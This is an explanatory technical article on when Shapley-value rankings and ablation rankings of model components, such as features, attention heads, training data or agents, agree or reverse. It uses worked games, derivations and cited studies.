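# When Shapley-value rankings and ablation rankings of model components agree

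## What do Shapley rankings and ablation rankings measure?

A component ranking orders the parts of a machine-learning model, or of a system made of several models, by how much each contributes to the whole's behaviour. The parts may be input features, neurons, attention heads (the units of a transformer network that move information between positions in a text or image), documents, training examples or whole agents. Researchers use these rankings to trace a behaviour to its source in a network, to find bad training data, or to decide which agent in a team needs work. Two common scores for ranking components are ablation scores and Shapley values. An ablation score measures how far performance falls when a component is removed. A Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, is a component's average contribution over all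 the groups of other components it could join.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) unifies 26 explanation methods by describing each with three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarizes the measurements for the user. Shapley and ablation scores can differ in the third choice alone. If the first two choices are the same, both scores summarize the same set of measurements, but they can still rank the components in opposite orders.

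### Coalitions and the value function

Teams of language-model agents are a convenient example because an experimenter can leave an agent out. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of five agents, each with its own role, prompt and tools, on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. The agents are the components, and N is the set of all five. A coalition S is any subset of N that is kept while the rest are left out. Five agents form 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, including the full team and the empty one.

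The value function v gives every coalition a number v(S), which in this example is its average success on the tasks. Suppose three agents succeed on 40 percent of tasks and the same three together with agent i succeed on 55 percent. The marginal contribution of i to that coalition, v(S∪{i}) − v(S), is then 15 points. It may be negative, since an agent can get in the way. (Lu and colleagues score the effect of intervening on an agent, so in their notation the removal of a useful agent has a negative score. The more usual convention, followed from here on, gives a useful component a positive one.)

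Other components need other value functions. For a model's input features, v(S) is the prediction with only the features in S present (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). For training data, *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) uses the validation accuracy of a model trained only on S. There is more than one way to remove a feature or an agent, and the choice can change v(S) and therefore either ranking. A Shapley ranking and an ablation ranking based on different value functions may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to averaging.

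### The three scores

To get a Shapley value, put the n components in a random order and add them one at a time. Each component makes some marginal contribution at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value φ_i is the average of that contribution over all n! orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write it in this form, where P(i) is the set of components that come before i:

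φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [ v(P(i)∪{i}) − v(P(i)) ]

Many orders place the same components ahead of i. A given coalition S comes before i in exactly |S|!·(n−|S|−1)! orders, because one can arrange the members of S in any way, then place i, then arrange the remaining components in any way. Collecting equal terms gives the subset formula:

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|!·(n−|S|−1)!/n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

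The leave-one-out score of component i is v(N) − v(N without i), the drop in value when only i is removed from the full set. Computing it for every component takes n+1 evaluations of v, compared with 2ⁿ for exact Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey call exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Beyond that, practitioners estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

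Between these two lies the coalition-ablation score, the average drop from removing i when a random set of other components is out as well. In its simplest version each other component stays with probability p, independently of the rest. If p = 1/2, every coalition of the others is equally likely, and the score is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power:

β_i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ over all S without i of [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

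If p = 1, all other components stay in place and the score equals the leave-one-out score. Experimenters usually remove many components at once because the components interact. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) first reports ablating attention heads one by one, and the results suggest that information flows from image to text through many heads rather than a single specialised one. It then introduces a method that ablates 75 percent of the heads at a time. Ablating more than 50 percent gave scores that reached the same level of faithfulness with fewer heads, and the results changed little within that range.

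Each of these scores is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Game theorists call such an average a semivalue, and they call it regular if every size from 0 to n−1 has positive weight. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are regular, but the leave-one-out score is not, because it gives zero weight to every size except n−1.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains the difference by drawing a coalition size first and then a coalition of that size. The size is uniformly distributed for the Shapley value, binomially distributed for the Banzhaf value, and always n−1 for leave-one-out. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) also contrasts Shapley's equal weight on each size with Banzhaf's equal weight on each subset. The total weights for a team of five agents are as follows.

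| Score | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coalition ablation, p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Coalition ablation, p = 1/4 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores over all submodels. The ordinary leave-one-out score is one term in that average, with weight 1/n. This weight is 1/5 for five agents and 1/1000 for a thousand attention heads. In a large model, the Shapley value therefore depends almost entirely on coalitions that are not tested in a leave-one-out experiment.

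### A game with reversed rankings

Three components are enough to turn one ranking upside down. Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk (2022), in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games*, give a small value function w on components a, b and c:

| Coalition | abc | ab | ac | bc | c | b | a | empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Component a comes first in two of the six orders and adds 1 each time. In one order it joins b alone and adds 8 − 3 = 5, and in another it joins c alone and adds 7 − 5 = 2. In the last two orders it comes last and adds 9 − 6 = 3. Its Shapley value is the average, (1 + 1 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 3)/6 = 2.5. The same arithmetic gives the values for b and c.

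| Component | Joins the empty set | Joins one other | Completes the set | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 (to b), 2 (to c) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 7 (to a), 1 (to c) | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 2 |
| c | 5 | 6 (to a), 3 (to b) | 1 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 1 |

Shapley values rank the components c, b, a, while leave-one-out scores rank them a, b, c. An engineer with room for only one component would therefore keep c under the Shapley ranking and a under the leave-one-out ranking. Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk state only the Banzhaf order, c, b, a, because they use w for a different purpose, but the other two columns follow from their numbers. Nothing about w is pathological. Every marginal contribution is positive, and the order reverses because c adds most to the small coalitions and least to the largest one.

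Two ablation rankings of this game can also be the reverse of each other, depending on how often the other components are removed. If each other component stays with probability p, the coalition-ablation score of c exceeds that of b by 2 − 3p, and the score of b exceeds that of a by the same amount. Coalition ablation therefore gives the Shapley order when p is below 2/3 and the leave-one-out order when p is above it. At exactly 2/3, all three components score 3.

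### Measuring agreement

A Shapley ranking and an ablation ranking agree on two components i and j if the difference between their Shapley values has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) as the difference between their ablation scores. The rankings agree in full if they agree on all n(n−1)/2 pairs of the n components.

A tie in both rankings counts as agreement under this definition. A tie in one and a strict order in the other counts as a failure, though a milder one than a reversal. Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk allow ties in their rankings, while Wang and Jia assume that users break ties at random, and so treat any tie as a possible change of order. The choice of convention matters most for leave-one-out scores with coarse value functions. If v(S) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, leave-one-out can mark a component only as critical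 or irrelevant, and most of the ranking consists of ties. Some ties occur in all the scores, because components that contribute equally to every coalition tie under every semivalue.

Two rankings of fifty features are unlikely to agree on every pair, so empirical papers report measures of partial agreement. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 for a full reversal, as in game w, to +1. With ties, this formula cannot reach +1 even for identical rankings, so a corrected version, tau-b, is preferable. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks, and it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. Both measures are symmetric, so neither shows which ranking is right. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses tau to judge other quality measures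 against a Shapley ranking, but it assumes that this ranking is the gold standard, and tau provides no evidence for that assumption.

Two rankings can have a fairly high rho and still put many pairs in opposite orders. *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (2026) compares two rankings of seven groups of features in a model of Chinese shares. One ranking uses SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions. The other uses the change in AUC (a measure of how well the model separates two classes) when a group is left out. Rho was 0.54 and tau was 0.24. If there were no ties, that tau means 13 of the 21 pairs were in the same order and 8 were reversed. These figures do not isolate the effect of averaging, because SHAP divides up predictions while the ablation ranking uses AUC. The largest drop in AUC was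 also only 0.009, so part of the ablation order could be noise.

Noise alone can lower the correlation between two rankings, because a ranking that changes from run to run cannot be expected to match another one, whatever the underlying value function. Wang and Jia scored 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, in five training runs that differed only in the random seed. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, compared with 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

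The other popular measure is top-k overlap, the share of the top k components that both rankings have in common. This is close to what users want. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they rely on. Eighteen also looked at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features that interested them. The paper's six measures, based on these answers, include top-k overlap, stricter versions that also require matching ranks or signs, rank correlation, and the share of pairs in the same order.

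Overlap and correlation can disagree. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) ranks 47 features by SHAP and compares the rankings across models. The correlations over the full list were between 0.83 and 0.98, mostly because most features had little importance in every model. The top-five sets had a mean Jaccard similarity (shared members divided by all members of either set) of only 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five, and one pair of models shared only one feature. When the study retrained each model with new seeds, the tree-based models showed the opposite pattern. Their top-five sets were the most stable of any model's, but the order of their many near-zero features changed. Overlap can also miss a complete reversal. In game w, the two rankings put every pair in opposite order, yet the top-two sets, {c, b} and {a, b}, still have an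 overlap of one half.

All of these measures also depend on whether components are ranked by signed score or by magnitude. A harmful component comes last in a signed ranking but may come first in a ranking by magnitude. Krishna and colleagues choose top features by magnitude, which suits a question about what influenced a prediction. Someone discarding the worst training data needs the sign. Agreement between signed rankings does not imply agreement between rankings by magnitude, or vice versa. For example, if i and j have Shapley values 1 and −2 and leave-one-out scores 3 and −1, then i ranks above j in both signed lists, but by magnitude j ranks above i in the Shapley list and below it in the leave-one-out list. Signed and magnitude rankings are identical when no component ever lowers the value, because no score is then negative. The pairwise definition of agreement given above uses signed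 scores.

### Equal values and equal rankings

Two methods can produce different numbers but the same order. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, yet most of them expected the methods to agree on which features come first.

Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(empty set), a property called efficiency. In any single order, each component's contribution starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions sum to this total, and averaging over orders preserves it. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to the same total. In game w, the Shapley values sum to 9, the leave-one-out scores to 6 and the Banzhaf values to 9.75. Efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from the other scores, according to *Explaining by Removing*; all of them satisfy symmetry and additivity and give a score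 of zero to a component that never contributes.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky go further and offer a proof that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They split the orders into those in which i comes last and the rest. Component i comes last in one order out of n, and its contribution there is its leave-one-out score, so

φ_i = (terms from orders in which i is not last) + (1/n) · (leave-one-out score of i)

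They argue that if i contributes anything to smaller coalitions, the first term is not zero and the two scores cannot coincide. But the scores can still coincide, because a non-zero first term can be exactly large enough to make up the difference. This happens whenever the value function is additive, meaning that each component adds the same amount to every coalition. Their paper contains such a case, a value function built from attention flows in which each token of a layer adds its outflow regardless of which other tokens are present. The correct condition is that i's average contribution over the orders in which it is not last equals its leave-one-out score. Outside additive functions that would be something of a coincidence, so the proposition's practical message still holds.

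It has little bearing on rankings, though. Wang and Jia point out that multiplying every Shapley value by a positive constant preserves the order. Adding a constant to every score does too. Consider two components with v(a) = 2, v(b) = 1, v(ab) = 5 and v(empty set) = 0. The Shapley values are 3 and 2, and the leave-one-out scores are 4 and 3. Each component's two scores differ, but the order is the same. Two components always have the same order under both scores, because the gap between a and b is v(a) − v(b) in each case. A third component adds coalitions that can make the two gaps differ, so game w has the fewest components that allow a reversal.

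## When do the two rankings order a pair of components the same way?

Two rankings agree fully when they order every pair of components, i and j, the same way. For any coalition S that contains neither, S∪{i} and S∪{j} are sibling sets, meaning that they have the same members except that one has i where the other has j. The sibling gap is the difference in their values, v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}). If a team of agents succeeds on 55 percent of tasks with i as a member and on 50 percent with j in its place, the gap is 5 points.

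Each set S that contains neither i nor j gives one gap, so a pair has 2ⁿ⁻² gaps. Let d_k be the average gap over the sets of size k, of which there are C(n−2, k), the number of ways to choose k of the other n−2 components. In a team of five agents, each pair has eight gaps: one with no other agent present (d_0), three with one other agent (d_1), three with two others (d_2) and one with all three others (d_3).

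### The Shapley difference as an average of gaps

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, prove that the difference between two Shapley values depends only on these gaps. The proof needs nothing beyond the subset formula. Fix one coalition S of size k that contains neither i nor j. Each of the two components can join S itself, or join S after the other one has already joined:

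| Component | Joins S | Joins S after the other |
|---|---|---|
| i | v(S∪{i}) − v(S) | v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}) |
| j | v(S∪{j}) − v(S) | v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) |

Subtracting the second row from the first cancels v(S) in the left column and v(S∪{i,j}) in the right column. Each column is left with the sibling gap, v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}). Suppose a score gives weight q_k to each coalition of size k. When S has size k, the left column has weight q_k and the right column has weight q_(k+1), so S adds (q_k + q_(k+1)) times its gap to the difference between the scores of i and j.

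For the Shapley value, q_k = k!(n−k−1)!/n!. Adding the next weight gives

q_k + q_(k+1) = k!(n−k−2)! · [(n−k−1) + (k+1)] / n! = k!(n−k−2)!/(n−1)! = 1/[(n−1) · C(n−2, k)]

The bracket equals n, which turns n! into (n−1)!. There are C(n−2, k) coalitions of size k, each with this weight, so together they have weight 1/(n−1) whatever k is. Summing over sizes gives the identity on which the rest of the argument depends:

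φ_i − φ_j = (d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(n−2)) / (n−1)

The Shapley difference is the plain average of the n−1 numbers d_0 to d_(n−2). Coalitions that contain both components, or neither, cancel out of the difference, so they affect how large the two Shapley values are but not which is larger. For five agents, that leaves 16 of the 32 coalitions.

Jia and colleagues use the identity to estimate the differences between Shapley values from random coalitions, then recover the values from those differences and the known total. Their method needs on the order of n(log n)² evaluations of v, compared with n² log n for sampling orders. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) uses the identity to show that if swapping one prompt for another never changes the value by more than some amount, their Shapley values differ by at most that amount. The same bound holds for leave-one-out scores, because the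 difference between two of them is a single sibling gap.

### The exact condition

Subtracting the leave-one-out score of j from that of i cancels v(N) and leaves v(N without j) − v(N without i). If S contains every component except i and j, then N without j is S∪{i} and N without i is S∪{j}, so the difference is the gap for this S. This is the largest possible S and the only one of size n−2, so its gap is d_(n−2).

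Shapley and leave-one-out scores order i and j the same way if and only if d_(n−2) and the average of d_0, …, d_(n−2) are both positive, both negative, or both zero.

Other semivalues weight the same numbers differently. Wang and Jia give the general formula, in which d_k has weight (q_k + q_(k+1)) · C(n−2, k). These weights always add to 1. For a team of five, they are as follows:

| Score | d_0 | d_1 | d_2 | d_3 |
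|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coalition ablation, p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Coalition ablation, p = 1/4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since d_(n−2) is one of the n−1 numbers in the Shapley average, it moves that average towards agreement, but its effect shrinks as n grows. Let A be the average of the remaining numbers, d_0 to d_(n−3). The two scores strictly reverse the pair exactly when A and d_(n−2) have opposite signs and A is larger in absolute value than d_(n−2)/(n−2). Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads and head i scores 10 points higher than head j on leave-one-out. If j leads i by an average of just over 0.01 points across the smaller sizes, the Shapley value ranks j first. In such a case, measuring the leave-one-out gap more precisely cannot settle the Shapley order, however large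 the gap is.

The two rankings always agree on a pair if d_0, …, d_(n−2) are all positive or all negative. Wang and Jia's theory of robustness to noise is about pairs of this kind. They count a pair as distinguishable only if every d_k is at least some positive threshold, and then ask how much noise in v it takes to change the order. Without noise, the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores all order these pairs the same way. Wang and Jia's result that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise therefore compares the scores only on pairs where they already agree, and doesn't apply to pairs whose gaps change sign with size.

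### Two components and three

With two components there is only one gap, d_0, so the average gap equals the last one, and the signed Shapley and ablation rankings always agree. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* proves that every regular semivalue orders two components by the value each has on its own, and the argument also applies to leave-one-out.

Rankings by magnitude have no such guarantee, even here. Let v(empty set) = 0, v(a) = 0, v(b) = −3 and v(ab) = −1, so that b lowers the value and adding a recovers part of the loss. The Shapley values are 1 for a and −2 for b, and the leave-one-out scores are 2 for a and −1 for b. Both signed rankings put a first, but by magnitude the Shapley ranking puts b first while the leave-one-out ranking still puts a first.

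A third component, c, adds a second comparison between a and b. The difference d_0 = v(a) − v(b) compares them without c, and d_1 = v(ac) − v(bc) compares them with c present. Their leave-one-out scores differ by d_1, and their Shapley values differ by (d_0 + d_1)/2. The two rankings put a and b in strictly opposite orders exactly when d_0 and d_1 have opposite signs and d_0 is larger in absolute value.

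Game w, the three-component example of a full reversal, meets this condition. For a and b, d_0 = 1 − 3 = −2 and d_1 = 7 − 6 = +1, so a contributes 2 less than b when each is alone but 1 more when c is present. The average of these gaps is −0.5, which is the difference between the Shapley values of a (2.5) and b (3). The other pairs have the same pattern, with gaps of −2 and +1 for b and c and of −4 and +2 for a and c, so the whole ranking is reversed.

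Changing one entry of w, the value of the coalition ac, is enough to produce every case for a and b. In all these versions, adding a component still never lowers the value.

| w(ac) | d_0 | d_1 | Leave-one-out order | Shapley difference | Shapley order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | −1 | b first | −1.5 | b first |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | tie | −1 | b first |
| 7 (game w) | −2 | +1 | a first | −0.5 | b first |
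| 8 | −2 | +2 | a first | 0 | tie |
| 9 | −2 | +3 | a first | +0.5 | a first |

Leave-one-out scores tie whenever d_1 = 0, regardless of what the components do alone. Shapley values tie only when d_0 and d_1 cancel exactly or are both zero. If both are zero, the pair ties in both rankings, so the rankings agree.

The Banzhaf value also gives d_0 and d_1 equal weight when n = 3, so with three components it always orders a pair as the Shapley value does. With four or more components, the two values can order a pair differently. When n = 4, for example, the Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while the Shapley weights are 1/3 each.

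### Removing many components at once

Coalition ablation connects the two scores. The tool for seeing how is the multilinear extension, which Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined as a way to extend v from whole coalitions to probabilities. Let component m stay with probability x_m, independently of the others. The expected value is then

f(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ over all S of [product of x_m for m in S] · [product of (1 − x_m) for m not in S] · v(S)

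If every x_m is 0 or 1, f is simply v of the coalition that remains. No variable appears with a power above one, so the slope of f in x_i is the value of f at x_i = 1 minus its value at x_i = 0. That is the expected marginal contribution of i. Setting every probability to the same p gives, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes it out,

slope in x_i = Σ over all S without i of p^|S| · (1−p)^(n−1−|S|) · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

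This is the coalition-ablation score of i at keep-probability p. At p = 1/2 it is the Banzhaf value (Owen, 1975, *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*).

Let g(p) be the score of i minus the score of j. The earlier cancellation applies again. Draw a random S from the n−2 other components, keeping each with probability p. When i joins, j is present with probability p and absent with probability 1−p, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Both cases leave the sibling gap of S, and their probabilities add up to 1. So g(p) is the expected sibling gap, and sorting by size gives

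g(p) = Σ for k from 0 to n−2 of C(n−2, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−2−k) · d_k

At p = 0 only d_0 survives, so g(0) compares the two components alone. At p = 1 only d_(n−2) survives, so g(1) is the leave-one-out difference. The Shapley difference is the integral of g from 0 to 1. To see this, use the identity

∫ p^k (1−p)^(m−k) dp from 0 to 1 = k!(m−k)!/(m+1)!

With m = n−2, each term C(n−2, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−2−k) integrates to 1/(n−1), so the integral of g is the average of the d_k. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses the same identity to recover Shapley scores for single features and groups of interacting features from coalition-ablation scores. The identity can also be explained without calculus. If every component arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the arrivals form a random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value. When a component arrives at time p, each of the others has already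 arrived with probability p, so averaging over arrival times is the same as averaging over p.

On a plot of g against the keep-probability p, the leave-one-out difference is the curve's height at p = 1, and the Shapley difference is the signed area under the curve. The two rankings order the pair the same way when this height and area have the same sign.

For a and b in game w, g(p) = −2(1−p) + p = 3p − 2. This is a straight line from −2 at p = 0 to +1 at p = 1, and the signed area under it is −0.5. It crosses zero at p = 2/3, the keep-probability at which the ablation ranking of a and b reverses.

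If Shapley and leave-one-out scores strictly reverse a pair, the area under g and its height at the leave-one-out end have opposite signs. Since g is continuous, it must cross zero, so coalition ablation changes from one order to the other at some removal rate. The area must also equal the height of g at some p, so for each pair some removal rate reproduces the Shapley difference exactly. But that rate can vary from pair to pair, and a single experiment need not reproduce the whole Shapley ranking.

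In a large model, coalition ablation at a fixed p depends mainly on a narrow range of coalition sizes. Suppose an experiment on 1,000 attention heads removes each head with probability 75 percent, close to the share ablated in the vision-language study described earlier. For any pair of heads, about 95 percent of the weight falls on gaps measured with 222 to 277 of the other 998 heads still in place. The Shapley value gives those sizes less than 6 percent of its weight. Removing many heads at once captures interactions that leave-one-out cannot detect, but that alone does not make the result an approximate Shapley ranking.

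### How often the order can flip

The signs of d_0, …, d_(n−2), read in sequence, limit how often coalition ablation can change its mind about a pair as p varies. For p strictly between 0 and 1, let t = p/(1−p), which runs from 0 to infinity. Then

g(p) = (1−p)^(n−2) · Σ for k from 0 to n−2 of C(n−2, k) · d_k · t^k

The factor in front is positive, so g has the same sign as a polynomial in t whose coefficients have the same signs as the d_k. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots of this polynomial is at most the number of sign changes in its coefficients, skipping zeros, and differs from it by an even number. A pair therefore never flips if its d_k have no sign changes, flips exactly once if they have one, and flips either twice or not at all if they have two (if g touches zero without crossing it, the order does not flip). No pair flips more than n−2 times, because the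 polynomial has degree at most n−2.

Freixas (2009), in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*, gives two voting games that illustrate the rule, with v = 1 for a winning coalition and v = 0 for a losing one. The smaller game has eight voters. A coalition wins if it contains at least four of voters 4 to 8, together with either voter 1 or both voters 2 and 3. Compare voter 1 with voter 4. From Freixas's counts of marginal contributions one can work out that d_4 = 1/15, d_5 = −1/3 and all the other d_k are zero. There is one sign change, and g(p) = p⁴(1−p)(1−3p) has its one flip at p = 1/3. (The formula printed for voter 4 lacks a factor of 4, but the tabulated values for voters 1 and 4 are correct.)

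The Shapley value ranks voter 4 ahead of voter 1, by 33/210 to 25/210, and so does the Banzhaf value, by 10/64 to 9/64. Coalition ablation at p = 1/4 ranks voter 1 ahead, by 0.0146 to 0.0139. Leave-one-out ties them at zero, since the other seven voters still win if any one leaves. In game w, heavier removal made the ablation order match the Shapley order, but here it makes the two orders differ. Which removal rates match the Shapley order depends on where in the sequence the large gaps lie.

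Freixas's other game has ten voters. For voters 1 and 4, the non-zero averages are d_2 = 1/28, d_3 = −1/14, d_4 = 3/14 and d_5 = 3/28. Their sign changes twice, so the rule allows two flips, but none occurs. g is positive whenever 0 < p < 1, because coalition ablation always mixes the negative d_3 with the positive averages on either side, which outweigh it. Adding each voter only to coalitions of exactly three others would give the opposite order, since Freixas counts 7 such coalitions that voter 1 turns from losing to winning and 10 that voter 4 does.

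## How do redundancy and synergy drive the rankings apart?

If each component added a fixed amount to every coalition it joined, the gap between components i and j would never change, and any way of averaging would rank them in the same order. Interactions between components, whether redundancy or synergy, can change the sign of the gap and so reverse the ranking. Redundant components do the same job, so together they are worth less than the sum of what each is worth alone, while components with synergy are worth more than that sum.

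### Interaction terms

The interaction term m(S) is the part of the value that appears only when every member of S is present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. For a single component it is v({i}) − v(empty set), and for a pair it is whatever the pair adds beyond what its members add separately. In general, m(S) is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the terms of all the smaller sets inside S. Inclusion–exclusion gives it directly:

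m(S) = Σ over all T inside S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

The terms for all subsets of S add up to v(S), so together the terms contain the same information as the value function. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes the term for S as an AND relationship among the members of S, meaning that removing any member removes the whole term.

When i joins a coalition S, it brings in the terms that contain i and whose other members are already in S. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) state a general form of this identity in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*:

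v(S∪{i}) − v(S) = Σ over all T inside S of m(T∪{i})

For the leave-one-out score, S is everything except i, so i gets every term that contains it:

leave-one-out score of i = Σ over all S containing i of m(S)

For the Shapley value, add the components in random order. The term m(S) arrives with the last member of S, and each of the |S| members is equally likely to be last. So

φ_i = Σ over all S containing i of m(S)/|S|

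The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members, as *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) also notes, whereas the leave-one-out score gives each member the whole term. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves both formulas for the input features of a neural network. Its example is a classifier that recognises study rooms with the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the scene. The Shapley values are 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp. The leave-one-out scores are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp.

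Deng and colleagues object that leave-one-out counts the same interaction several times. In this example, its scores add up to 9 points, although the output is only 5. The objection is sound if the scores are supposed to divide up the output, but it doesn't affect the ranking here. Both scores give the same ranking, and the book leads the desk by exactly 3 points under each.

The lead is the same because the only interaction contains both objects. A term that contains both i and j adds the same amount to each one's score, under either formula, and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only terms that contain exactly one of the two affect their order. Let D_r be the sum of m(S) over the sets of size r that contain i but not j, minus the same sum for sets that contain j but not i. Then

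leave-one-out difference = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_(n−1)

Shapley difference = D_1 + D_2/2 + … + D_(n−1)/(n−1)

Coalition ablation that keeps each component with probability p multiplies D_r by p^(r−1), because component i affects a term of size r only if the term's other r−1 members are all kept.

If no two of the D_r have opposite signs, all these scores put the pair in the same order. The order can reverse only if large sets favour one component and smaller sets favour the other. In game w, components a and b have D_1 = −2 and D_2 = +3. Leave-one-out adds these to get +1, while the Shapley value halves D_2 before adding and gets −0.5.

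### Redundancy

*Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025) gives an example with three features, of which 2 and 3 are strongly correlated. A coalition's value is the predictive performance of a model that uses only the features in that coalition. The second row of numbers follows from the first.

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
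| v | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| m | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | −7 | −3 |

The −7 term for features 2 and 3 represents their redundancy, since having both is worth no more than having one. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 3/2 + 3/2 − 3/3 = 2, and features 2 and 3 each have 7 + 3/2 − 7/2 − 3/3 = 4. The leave-one-out scores are 3 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two. For features 1 and 2, D_1 = −7 and D_2 = 3 − (−7) = 10, so coalition ablation ranks feature 2 above feature 1 when the keep-probability is below 0.7 and below it when the keep-probability is above 0.7.

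Feature 1 also has some synergy with the other features, since it adds nothing alone and 3 when combined with either of them. The rankings would still be reversed without this synergy. If feature 1 added 3 to every coalition, the Shapley values would be 3, 3.5 and 3.5, and the leave-one-out scores would still be 3, 0 and 0.

Gourvès and colleagues argue that feature 1 should come first, because the smallest sets that reach the top value of 10 are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so a ranking has to tie them, and only a ranking with feature 1 at the top leads to one of those two sets. The Shapley order puts features 2 and 3 first, so keeping its top two features gives a value of 7.

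The proposed rule, lex-cel, ranks features by how often they appear among the best coalitions and breaks ties by how often they appear among the next best. It puts feature 1 first. Computing lex-cel requires going through every coalition, so a fast approximation is also proposed. The approximation is the leave-one-out score plus the same constant for every feature, so it gives exactly the leave-one-out order. It provably matches lex-cel when v is monotone (adding a feature never lowers the value) and all coalitions of size n−1 have different values.

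The experiments held the k top-ranked features of each data point fixed, perturbed the others 1,000 times and measured the error. Lex-cel beat SHAP in the vast majority of cases, and the approximation also beat SHAP, though by less. This test rewards sets of features that work well together, which is the intended purpose, so a second copy of a feature already in the set wastes one of the k places.

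The argument for the Shapley order is that rankings have other uses, such as choosing a single feature to keep. Feature 2 or 3 alone gives a value of 7, while feature 1 alone gives 0. Leave-one-out scores are also dangerous if someone deletes every feature that scores zero. Deleting either feature 2 or feature 3 leaves the value at 10, but deleting both reduces it to 0. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this mutual masking in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, meaning that each copy hides the importance of the other.

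I would not read either order as a stable fact about the features, though, because it depends on the number of copies.

Suppose there are k copies of the redundant feature. Feature 1 adds 3 points unless it arrives before all of them, so its Shapley value is 3k/(k+1). The copies share the rest of the 10 points equally.

| Copies | Shapley, feature 1 | Shapley, each copy | Leave-one-out, feature 1 | Leave-one-out, each copy | Order |
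|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 10 | same |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | reversed |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3 | 0 | reversed |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3 | 0 | same |

Leave-one-out ablation gives the redundant feature a score of zero as soon as there is a second copy, while the Shapley value lowers its score gradually as copies are added. The rankings therefore disagree only when there are two or three copies, and agree again at four or more.

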